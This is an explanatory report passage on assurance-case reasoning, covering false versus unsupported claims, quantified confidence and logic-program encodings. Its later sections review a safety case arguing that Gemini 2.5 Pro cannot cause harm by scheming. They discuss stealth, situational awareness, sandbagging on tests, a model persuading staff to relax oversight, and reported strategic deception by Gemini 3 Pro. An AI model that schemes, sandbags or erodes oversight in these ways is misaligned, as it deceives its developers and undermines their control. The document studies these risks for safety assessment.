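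When they turn from confidence to risk, Bloomfield and Rushby do ask what happens if the argument is wrong. They write the overall risk as

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is correct, and R_not-ok is the risk without the argument. Suppose that, for a metal press, P_ok is 95%, R_ok is one injury in a million hours, and R_not-ok is one in a thousand hours. The overall risk is about 51 injuries in a million hours, and 50 of them come from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. The company would learn more from a better estimate of R_not-ok than from a better estimate of R_ok.

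### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Numbers are attractive because people can interpret words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where differing interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to a major strategic failure. They also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on precise risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals.

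Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, are the best-known critics of quantified confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they examined twelve techniques. Most of the proposals included one worked example with a plausible result, and only two included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs, often to extreme values, to see whether the results were still plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. They published a shorter version as a journal article in 2017.

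Some counterexamples involve arguments with many subclaims. Suppose nineteen of an argument's twenty subclaims have a confidence of 95% and the other has a confidence of 0. The average is about 90%, so an assessor who looked only at the average might accept a system with a known fault. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one bad subclaim among many. They reply that nobody should calculate anything until the argument has passed the logical assessment, and that this argument would fail it. They write that the parent claim would be "false or unsupported", although under their 2024 rule for ordinary blocks it could only be unsupported.

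This is a good answer, but it means their numbers do not replace the three statuses. A false subclaim stops the assessment before the calculation begins, so the calculation only compares degrees of confidence in claims the assessors have already accepted as true.

Graydon and Holloway also object that the result can depend on how an author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since such arguments usually divide naturally and smaller parts would deserve less confidence. Their weighted formula provides a better reply, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts together keep the weight of the subclaim they replaced, although someone then has to justify the weights.

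The most revealing counterexample concerns an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues had assessed this argument with a Bayesian network. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the list is complete, and the confidence in safety that the network calculated hardly changed. Bloomfield and Rushby compare these results with their own method.

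| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao's network | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

Graydon and Holloway find it implausible that such a large change would have so little effect. Bloomfield and Rushby consider their own values appropriate and add that they would have rejected the argument in the bottom row as unsound before calculating anything.

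Both columns fit the formula for P(C), with "the list is complete" as A. In each, the system has a 90% probability of being safe if the list is complete. If it is incomplete, the network's results match a probability of about 86.4%, while Bloomfield and Rushby's match a probability of 0. Neither value comes from the argument, which concerns only what follows from a complete list. An incomplete list might omit a trivial hazard or a deadly one, and an engineer would have to study the hazards that the list could have missed to find out which. The figure of 0.009% is correct as a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, but treating it as the probability itself would mean that the system is almost certainly dangerous because its hazard list is almost certainly incomplete.

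Bloomfield and Rushby's reply does not answer Graydon and Holloway's main complaint. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses these techniques to help decide whether a critical system should enter service, though they do not claim that quantification is impossible. The 2025 report contains worked examples but no such study, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few practitioners in surveys and interviews have shown much enthusiasm for quantitative methods. They describe the probabilities in their own Bayesian network as "plucked from the air" and argue that the network's value lies in making assessors think about how the subclaims depend on one another.

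## Whether a step is an implication or an equivalence, and who can tell

The converse condition determines whether the Assurance 2.0 rule or the DNV rule gives the right verdict on a step. A reviewer can test the condition by supposing the sideclaim is true and a subclaim is false, then looking for a situation in which the parent claim is still true. One such situation shows that the step is only an implication.

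Each of the four interior kinds of block includes some steps that are equivalences and some that are not, so the kind of block does not determine whether a step is an equivalence.

### Concretion: definitions and stricter substitutes

The loose and precise claims in a concretion block are equivalent if the precise one defines the loose one. Murugesan and colleagues wrote a rule like this for the claim that their drone's software conforms to DO-178C's requirements on testing. Among other things, the test cases must cover the software's requirements, the software must pass the tests, and the tests must exercise the code's structure thoroughly enough. If "conforms" means only that the software meets every condition in the rule, software that fails one of them does not conform.

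The result changes if the loose claim is "the software is correct" and the precise one is "the software satisfies DO-178C". Bloomfield and Rushby count 71 objectives in DO-178C, including one about safeguards for loading the software into the aircraft. A company could neglect that objective and still have written correct software. DO-178C is then a stricter substitute for correctness, and failing to satisfy it does not make the claim of correctness false.

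Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, formalise a similar step. Their parent claim is that whenever a model of a system enters an alarm state, it eventually reaches a safe state. A program called a model checker searches the model's possible runs for one that breaks a formal specification. For the argument to work, every run the specification allows must satisfy the parent claim, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose the specification requires the model to reach a safe state one step after the alarm. A run that takes two steps breaks the specification but still satisfies the parent claim.

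A definition can also be too loose. The definition of the metal press as safe if it does not injure the operator, for example, omits visitors. That block is bad, but the converse condition holds because a press that injures its operator is not safe under any definition.

### Substitution: what incomplete test coverage leaves open

MC/DC stands for "modified condition/decision coverage". A decision is a point where a program chooses what to do, and its conditions are the true-or-false questions on which the choice depends. Suppose the press's program starts a stroke if the guard is closed and the operator is pressing the button. Full MC/DC requires tests in which the decision comes out both ways and in which changing each condition by itself changes the result, and three tests are enough for this decision.

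| Test | Guard closed | Button pressed | Stroke starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 show that the guard matters, and tests 1 and 3 show that the button matters. No test can execute unreachable code, so a program that contains any cannot achieve full coverage.

Suppose the testers leave out test 3. Coverage is incomplete, because they have not shown that the button makes any difference. But tests 1 and 2 have executed both branches of the decision. If the program contains nothing else, all its code has run, so none of it is unreachable. The parent claim "there is no unreachable code" is therefore true even though the subclaim "the tests achieved full MC/DC coverage" is false.

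In 2023, Varadarajan and colleagues described MC/DC testing as "equivalent" (their quotation marks) to demonstrating that there is no unreachable code. In a diagram of a similar step, they label the sideclaim "Equivalence justification", but they explain the step by saying only that coverage can justify the parent claim, which is an implication. Anyone who took the label literally would treat a missing test as proof of a defect.

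### Decomposition: parts, backups and ranges

The electric light needs its bulb, its switch and its wiring, so a failure in any of them makes "the light is OK" false. But an author might argue that a lift car will not fall because all four of its cables are sound, when any one cable can hold it. If one cable breaks, a subclaim is false, but the other three still hold the car.

When a block divides a claim over a range of cases, the converse condition has an exact form. Murphy and colleagues describe a template for claims that some property P holds for everything in a set S. The author chooses sets X₁ to Xₙ and shows that P holds throughout each of them. The argument is good if the sets together cover S:

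S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

The sets may also extend beyond S. For example, the claim might be that the press stops in time at every speed from 10 to 60 strokes per minute, with one subclaim for speeds from 0 to 40 and another for speeds from 40 to 80. If the press fails to stop in time only at 70, the second subclaim is false and the parent claim is true. For falsity to pass upward, the sets must also stay within S:

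X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ ⊆ S

Murphy and colleagues have another template, for finite sets, in which the author lists the members of S and shows that P holds for each. The list must match S exactly, so one member without the property refutes the parent claim. Murphy and colleagues prove that in both templates the parent claim is true if all its subclaims are true. In general, a false subclaim could make the parent claim false only in the template that lists the members.

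### Calculation: errors that cancel out

In the database example, the average wait stayed below its claimed limit although one input was wrong. Even a claim about an exact result can be true when the inputs are wrong. If 90% of requested items are in fast memory, which returns them at once, and every other item takes 100 milliseconds, the average wait is 10 milliseconds. If the true figures are 80% and 50 milliseconds, both inputs are wrong, but the average is still 10 milliseconds.

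The step becomes an equivalence if only one input can vary. Suppose the sideclaim establishes that every item outside fast memory takes exactly 100 milliseconds. If h is the proportion of items in fast memory, the average wait is 100(1 − h) milliseconds, which is at most 10 exactly when h is at least 0.9. If the true proportion were 0.88, the average would be 12 milliseconds and the parent claim would be false.

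### The order of three events

An example from Murphy and colleagues shows the difference between implication and equivalence using claims whose meaning is clear. They write "a precedes b" to mean that event b never happens unless event a has already happened. The parent claim is "a precedes b", and the subclaims are "a precedes c" and "c precedes b", where c is another event. If both subclaims are true, so is the parent claim.

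In the press, for example, a could be the guard closing, b the press striking and c the pump starting. The table shows three possible sequences.

| Sequence | Guard precedes pump | Pump precedes strike | Guard precedes strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard, pump, strike | true | true | true |
| pump, guard, strike | false | true | true |
| pump, strike | false | true | false |

The subclaims have the same truth values in the last two rows, but the parent claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule based only on the subclaims' truth values would therefore be wrong in one of those rows whether it assigned the parent "true" or "false".

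Murphy and colleagues do not need such a rule, because they define only when a case is supported. A claim with direct evidence is supported if the evidence is adequate. A claim with subclaims is supported if each subclaim is supported and the subclaims together imply it. They prove that the top claim of a supported case follows from these conditions. If a case is not supported, the definition does not determine whether its top claim is false. They checked an earlier version of this framework with the proof assistant Lean, so a fully formal treatment of assurance cases can omit the converse condition.

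### Translating an argument into a logic program

In the formal example, anyone can see from the definition of "precedes" that the step is one-way. Most assurance cases use ordinary sentences instead, which the Clarissa/ASCE tool does not interpret when it computes statuses. Either a person has to specify that a step is an equivalence, or another program has to infer this from the wording.

The tool can export an argument to s(CASP), which carries out answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can handle incomplete information. Bloomfield and colleagues translate an ordinary interior block into one rule:

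```
parent :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The program proves the parent claim if it can prove everything to the right of ":-". The last term applies only if someone has attached a defeater to the block or its parent claim.

The minus sign stands for strict negation. The program can prove "-p" only from a fact or rule that establishes that p is false. The other form, "not p", is negation as failure, which holds whenever the program cannot prove p. The three statuses of Assurance 2.0 correspond to different combinations of these two negations.

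| Status of p | Can the program prove p? | Can it prove -p? | Does "not p" hold? | Does "not -p" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no | no | yes |
| false | no | yes | yes | no |
| unsupported | no | no | yes | yes |

The rule for a block uses strict negation for its defeater so that an open doubt counts against the parent claim. If nobody has investigated the doubt, the program cannot prove "-defeater", so the rule does not apply and the parent claim stays unproved. With "not defeater" instead, the rule could apply despite the doubt, because "not defeater" holds for any doubt that nobody has confirmed.

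No ordinary block has a rule with "-parent" on the left, because such a rule would assert something that the block does not imply. In a case made only of ordinary blocks, the evidence may settle the claims at the bottom in any way. If every parent claim is true, all the blocks still hold, because an implication with a true conclusion is true. The blocks and the evidence are therefore consistent with every parent claim being true, so they cannot imply that any parent claim is false.

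### Running a three-claim program by hand

The press argument makes a program with three claims:

```
safe :- no_faults, software_only.
software_only.
-no_faults.
```

The top line is the block, with "safe" as the parent claim. The next line is the sideclaim, stated as a fact, that the controller could injure someone only through a software fault. The last line records that tests have refuted "the software has no faults".

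The program has one rule for "safe", which requires "no_faults". No fact or rule establishes "no_faults", so "safe" cannot be proved. The program has no rule for "-safe", so that cannot be proved either. "The controller is safe" is therefore unsupported.

If the last line is deleted, as though nobody had tested the software, both attempts fail in the same way. If the line is changed to "no_faults", the program proves "safe".

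### How "if and only if" brings the fallacy back

Logic programmers often want a program to treat a statement as false when nothing in the program establishes it. In 1978 the computer scientist Keith Clark described a way to justify this, now called Clark's completion. It collects all the rules for a statement and reads them together as "if and only if", so a statement with no rules or facts to establish it is false.

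Applied to the press, the completion turns the block into an equivalence:

safe ↔ no_faults ∧ software_only

It also makes "no_faults" false unless the program states it as a fact. These changes are separate, and the table shows how each one affects the status of "safe".

| What the program contains | Block read as "if" | Block read as "if and only if" | Clark's completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| no_faults | true | true | true |
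| nothing about software faults | unsupported | unsupported | false |
| -no_faults | unsupported | false | false |

Reading the block as "if and only if" has the same effect as the DNV rule with a true justification. This reading denies the antecedent, because the block does not rule out an interlock that keeps the press safe. Under Clark's completion, the controller even counts as unsafe when nobody has tested its software.

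The completion is reasonable for information that is meant to be complete. If a railway timetable lists every train and shows none at 9:15, there is no 9:15 train. But an assurance case does not list every reason why a system might be safe.

s(CASP) itself uses Clark's completion to work out whether "not p" holds. This does no harm, provided that people read "not safe" in its output as "the argument does not prove that the controller is safe". The danger is that in ordinary English "not safe" means "unsafe".

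### What the tools do with a false claim

Published accounts of what the tool supports are inconsistent. In October 2023, Varadarajan and colleagues wrote that they had extended it to handle refutations and defeaters at several levels, using three-valued logic. The defeaters report of May 2024 states in a note that the implementation did not support refutational reasoning. Yet in their confidence report of the same month, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "validity plugin" that evaluates arguments with defeaters by the method in the defeaters report.

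The two May 2024 reports are compatible if the plugin could mark claims unsupported because of a defeater but could not yet mark them false. That would not explain the 2023 statement, which may have described a prototype or a plan.

Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues repeated the logic programming rules in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (September 2024) and wrote that they enforce these rules to ensure validity. They also list the forms in which the tool exports claims, evidence, sideclaims and defeaters to s(CASP). None of these forms has a strictly negated claim on the left, so they cannot by themselves make a claim false, even where the rules for counter-evidence and exact defeaters would do so.

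The same paper demonstrates what the tools do when a lower claim fails. A programmer changes some code so that it depends on a version of log4j, a widely used software library, that has a known security flaw. The system detects the change and reruns its analysis, which finds that a security property no longer holds. It then generates a defeater with its own supporting argument and attaches it to the claim the change invalidated. The next claim up in an ordinary block then becomes unsupported, whether the defeater is exploratory or exact.

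Clarissa is built on Adelard's editor, ASCE. The datasheet for ASCE 5.1 describes a way to record defeaters in a node's text, and support for version 3 of GSN. By September 2026, Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of Clarissa listed tools for logical assessment and defeaters, but did not specify whether those tools pass "false" from a subclaim to its parent claim.

Even a complete implementation of the 2024 rules would not recognise an equivalence, because whether a sideclaim establishes an implication or an equivalence depends on what the sideclaim means. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes Clarissa as automatically enforcing the core principles of Assurance 2.0, but the tool can do this only for matters of form, such as the missing evidence and missing sideclaims that Varadarajan and colleagues mention among the errors it reports.

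### Whether a language model could tell

Language models can be used to interpret the claims. Murugesan and colleagues added language models that extract each claim's object, property and environment from the English text, so that authors need not enter them by hand, though in 2024 they called this support limited. In 2026, Bloomfield and Rushby listed among Clarissa's features a language model that translates claims into logic. They say the translation can be used to check consistency, completeness and some kinds of well-formedness, but they do not list a check for equivalence.

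Two other recent papers address different questions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review cases written in GSN. It formalises the criteria for a good review as logical predicates but leaves the claims in English, and it keeps a human reviewer involved. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats each case as a network of connected texts, partly to help distinguish cases written by people from those written by language models. A connection in such a network looks the same whether it represents an implication or an equivalence.

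*Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) comes closer by applying natural language inference to the chains of claims in an assurance case. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

The same task could also test the converse condition. Given the sideclaim about the light's three parts, a language model could classify "the switch is broken" and "the light is OK" as contradictory, so falsity may pass from the subclaim to its parent. For "the software has a fault" and "the controller is safe", the right answer would be neither entailment nor contradiction, because a fault does not always cause an injury.

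The model would be reliable only where the text contains enough information. It could identify a definition, or two speed ranges that extend beyond the range in the parent claim. It could not identify the press's interlock from an argument that never mentions it. It would need the design documents, and even these might not record that somebody had disconnected the interlock.

### Stating the converse condition in the argument

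For a given block, the author can settle the matter by stating the converse condition and justifying it separately. In the press program this means adding a rule:

```
-safe :- -no_faults, faults_injure.
```

The new sideclaim, "faults_injure", is that any software fault would lead to an injury. If the interlock works, nobody can establish this, so "-safe" remains unproved after a tester finds a bug. If engineers show that the interlock is useless and that every fault would injure someone, the same bug proves that the controller is unsafe.

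The original rule stays in force, unlike an argument displaced by an exact defeater, so it can still prove "safe" if the software turns out to have no faults. The two rules can contradict each other only if the program has proved both that the software has faults and that it has none.

The tool would need a different default for the new rule, which a block should have only if somebody has deliberately added it. At present the tool treats the written justification for a block as good unless someone attaches a defeater. That is reasonable for the implication, since the author has asserted it and explained why it holds. It would be wrong to assume the converse in the same way, because most authors have never considered it.

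Authors would not have to do this from scratch for every block. Bloomfield and Rushby expect most steps to apply well-established "theories", which are reusable arguments that specialists develop and review in advance. The specialists who write the theory of MC/DC testing could record, once for everyone who uses it, that full coverage rules out unreachable code but incomplete coverage does not show that there is any.

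When a step is specific to one system, that system's engineers have to do this work. Refuting the converse condition is much easier than establishing it. A reviewer of the press argument can refute it by pointing to a working interlock. To establish it, the engineers would have to examine the interlock and everything else that might prevent an injury, including equipment that the original argument did not need to mention.

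## Whether "false" and "unsupported" lead to different decisions

An engineer might object that the distinction between "false" and "unsupported" makes no practical difference, because nobody should put a system into service if its top claim is either one. The Assurance 2.0 and DNV rules would then differ only in the label for a system that would stay out of service either way.

The engineer is right about the immediate decision. Bloomfield and colleagues reserve their final assessment for arguments with no unsupported claims and no open doubts, so one of either is enough to delay approval. But what to do about the system next depends on whether the claim is false or unsupported.

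### What the developers have to do next

Suppose "the controller is safe" is unsupported because a test report for the metal press is missing. The developers can look for the report, repeat the test or find a different argument, and they may not need to change the press. If the claim is false, more argument cannot help, so the developers have to change the press or replace the claim with a true one, such as "the controller is safe at up to 30 strokes per minute".

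| What people know about the press | "The controller is safe" | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| A test report is missing | unsupported | find the report or repeat the test |
| The software has a bug, and nobody has studied the hardware interlock | unsupported | study the interlock or fix the bug |
| The software has a bug that can injure someone despite the interlock | false | change the press or the claim |

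The two rules can give different results for the middle row. If an assessor accepted the argument's justification, the DNV rule would make the claim false, and the company might redesign a press that its interlock already makes safe. Under the Assurance 2.0 rule, the company can still choose whether to work on the interlock or fix the bug, though it could waste weeks on the interlock when the bug would take an hour to fix.

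Developers can change the system without making the false subclaim true. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when a doubt exposes a flaw, developers might add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during operation and masks it. On the press, this could be a sensor that stops the stroke if a hand is in the way. "The software has no faults" would still be false, but the developers could use the sensor in a new argument that the controller is safe.

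The wording of the top claim also matters. It can say "the system is safe" or "the argument establishes that the system is safe". Bloomfield and colleagues point out that outsiders will read "unsupported" as "false" if the top claim has the second wording. This is because an argument that leaves open whether the system is safe has not established that it is.

A regulator and an engineer can therefore give different answers about the same press without contradicting each other. The regulator asks whether the company has shown that the press is safe, and can answer no even though nobody yet knows the answer to the engineer's question, which is whether the press is safe.

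### Three verdicts for an assessor

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors finish their work with a "sentencing statement" that gives their verdict and reasons. The model statement in Bloomfield and Rushby's work allows three verdicts: the system is adequately safe, the system is unsafe, or the case is insufficient to make a judgement. The assessor also declares, among other things, that they understand the system, have actively explored doubts, and have identified what evidence could prove their judgement wrong.

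The three verdicts correspond to "true", "false" and "unsupported", but an assessor's verdict need not match the status of the top claim. The model statement is based on the assurance case and "other relevant documentation", so the assessor can use facts that the argument leaves out. After a tester finds the bug in the press, the top claim is unsupported. If the assessor then reads in a maintenance log that somebody has disconnected the interlock, and confirms that the bug can now injure an operator, the right verdict is "unsafe".

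If "safe" and "unsafe" were the only verdicts, developers whose unfinished case was judged "unsafe" would not know whether to repair the system or finish the case.

### How an alarm can disappear among the gaps

Under the Assurance 2.0 rule, refuting a subclaim may not change the status of the top claim, and this problem is greatest in a large, unfinished argument. Suppose the press argument has 200 claims on five levels, and the developers still have half of them to deal with. A tester then refutes a claim near the bottom by discovering that the press can crush a hand. The parent claim was already unsupported because another subclaim was unfinished, so it stays unsupported, and so does every claim above it. A manager who looks only at the top claim sees no change.

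To tell an alarm from a gap, the manager has to check the claims and defeaters lower down.

The DNV rule keeps the alarm visible for longer, but not reliably. If the third of five justifications is uncertain, the parent claim at that level becomes uncertain, and the manager at the top does not see the alarm.

A better solution is to report the alarm separately. The tool could leave the parent claim unsupported and list every false claim beneath it. The Clarissa/ASCE tool already does something similar for defeaters. Developers can grade each active defeater by severity, and the tool reports the number in each category. Bloomfield and Rushby use three categories. A "significant" doubt needs eliminating or mitigating, "minor" doubts may be tolerable in small numbers (perhaps 10, but not 100), and "negligible" doubts are harmless even together. If the tool reported false claims in a similar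 way, the manager would know that something was wrong, and the tool would not have to report that the press was unsafe.

### Which mistake is worse

Marking a parent claim false because a subclaim is false can lead people to declare a safe system unsafe, but marking it only unsupported can lead them to treat a real warning as incomplete documentation.

Before a system enters service, marking a false claim "unsupported" should do little harm, because an unsupported claim also blocks approval. But a manager with a deadline might waive what looks like a gap in the evidence, when they would not have waived a known defect. Marking a claim "false" when it is only unsupported costs money at this stage, and an unnecessary redesign can introduce new faults.

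Both mistakes become more serious once people depend on the system. Suppose stopping a safe press for a week costs $10,000, and running an unsafe one for a week causes $1 million of harm on average. After a tester finds the bug, engineers think there is a 5% chance the controller is unsafe. The expected cost of running the press is 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000, while the expected cost of stopping it needlessly is 0.95 × $10,000, or $9,500. The company should stop the press, even though the controller is probably safe.

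In this example, the company has good reason to act while "the controller is safe" is still unsupported, and it does not have to treat the claim as false to do so.

The balance changes if the suspect controller runs a hospital's only ventilator, because switching it off could kill the patient. A mistaken verdict of "unsafe" may then be worse than a delay in responding to the alarm. The staff need to know that the danger is only possible, and how likely it is, but neither "false" nor "unsupported" includes that probability.

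### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A published safety case (an assurance case about safety) shows how these distinctions work in practice. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, but the form of the argument is still useful.

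Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They describe it as having two branches. The first is that to cause severe harm, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances). The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities.

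Let H be "the model can cause severe harm through scheming", S "it has the necessary stealth" and A "it has the necessary situational awareness". The argument is then

H → S ∧ A

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The argument is valid. If harm requires both capabilities and one is missing, the model cannot cause the harm.

The table applies the Assurance 2.0 rules to five findings that an assessor might make. The reviewers did not assign "true", "false" or "unsupported" to these claims.

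| Finding | It lacks stealth | It lacks awareness | Harm requires both | It cannot cause severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks both capabilities | true | true | true | true |
| It has awareness but not stealth | true | false | true | true |
| It has both | false | false | true | unsupported |
| The tests of both are inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | true | unsupported |
| It lacks both, but harm does not require both | true | true | false | unsupported |

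In the second row, a subclaim is false but the top claim is still true, because the lack of stealth is enough by itself. An assessor who considered the case refuted whenever a subclaim was refuted would be wrong here.

In the third row, the intermediate claim "the model lacks at least one of the capabilities" is false by its meaning, although the tool's rule for "or" blocks would only make it unsupported. Either way, the top claim is unsupported, because the model has two things it needs to cause severe harm but may need others. For example, in the pathways that Barrett and colleagues describe for a misaligned model acting on its own, the model must also be able to write and modify code, so a stealthy, aware model that was bad at programming could not follow any of them.

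Concluding from the third row that the model can cause severe harm would be denying the antecedent. Yet if an assessor used "harm requires both" as the justification and accepted it as true, the DNV rule would make the top claim false. That would mean the model can cause severe harm, although nobody has shown this.

### What two accidents show about the theory

Barrett and colleagues aim some of their strongest criticism at the theory that severe harm requires both capabilities. DeepMind supports part of this theory by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that is true, an AI model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause such harm.

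The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change, so causing the harm did not require stealth.

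The reviewers define severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's reported loss is less than half the financial threshold, so that incident is a weak counterexample. CrowdStrike's reported loss is well above the threshold, and one counterexample is enough to make "humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm" false.

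The theory above this false subclaim may still be true. Both incidents were accidents, and a scheming model has intentions to hide, so it might need more stealth than a careless programmer. But without the subclaim, the theory becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim. Barrett and colleagues likewise write that the incidents weaken the inference to top human-level stealth, not that they refute it.

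The accidents matter more to DeepMind's wording of the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This wording does not mention scheming, so it also covers harm without concealment. The reviewers recommend narrowing the claim or adding arguments that address the other ways harm could occur.

They also challenge the theory directly. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might find the information it needs in the text that people give it. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either capability could be enough, the argument has to take a different form:

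H → S ∨ A

¬S ∧ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The reviewers recommend changing "or" to "and" in the claim about what the model lacks. DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks both capabilities. In the second row of the table, where the model has awareness but not stealth, the top claim would become unsupported instead of true.

### What the reviewers found

Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the safety case separately to avoid adopting each other's opinions. Later, two of them each checked the logic of one branch and then criticised the other's work. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

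To offset the developers' natural tendency to look for support, the reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They found many gaps. The safety case did not define "severe harm". It also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, and whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software around it.

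The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the capabilities that would matter in real use. One reason is that other software might supply some of the stealth or awareness that the model lacks. Another is that DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. On their assessment, both "the model lacks stealth" and "the model lacks situational awareness" are best treated as unsupported.

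The reviewers also wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the safety case: one against its use of test results, one against its reliance on human oversight, and one against its failure to examine the organisation and processes around the model. Barrett and colleagues state that the counter-cases are meant to show that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur. If the counter-cases succeed, "the argument establishes that the model cannot cause severe harm" is false, while "the model cannot cause severe harm" is unsupported.

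Their recommendations fit an unsupported claim. They ask DeepMind to narrow the top claim, test the model together with the software it will use, and provide evidence that human oversight works. None of their remedies for particular doubts is to retrain or withdraw the model. The closest verdict in Bloomfield and Rushby's sentencing statement is that the case is insufficient to make a judgement.

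Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards appropriate to a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether Google had used it to make such a decision or had published it only as research. Many of the gaps would be less serious in a research paper.

### What Google has published since

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same argument to a later model, repeating that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm through the main misalignment threats Google considers. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth, and Google concluded that it fell short on both. If that conclusion is right, Gemini 3 Pro meets the stricter "and" condition that Barrett and colleagues later recommended, although their doubts about what such tests can show still apply.

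External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (updated April 2026) sets a threshold for models that do have both capabilities. At that threshold, a model has enough stealth and awareness that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is weaker than saying that the model can undermine human control, and it matches "unsupported" in the third row of the table.

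A model that reaches the threshold has to undergo periodic risk assessments. Google can still accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Either would be a new safety argument that did not depend on the model being unable to scheme. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), on a newer model, covers the model's capabilities as well as monitoring and other means of controlling it.

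### Acting on an unsupported claim

AI companies also take precautions before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the classification as indicating that the model "could potentially assist" with developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a possibility does not make the claim "the model cannot provide such help" false, but it can be enough reason for stronger safeguards.

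When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it formally designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level) and applies safeguards accordingly. At first, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the level for helping people develop such weapons, but further analysis confirmed that it had not.

In Assurance 2.0's terms, the claim "the model is below the critical level" went from unsupported to true. If Google had marked the claim false at the start, it would have been wrong about the model, even though the same safeguards would have been sensible. It would also have had less reason to do the analysis that settled the question.
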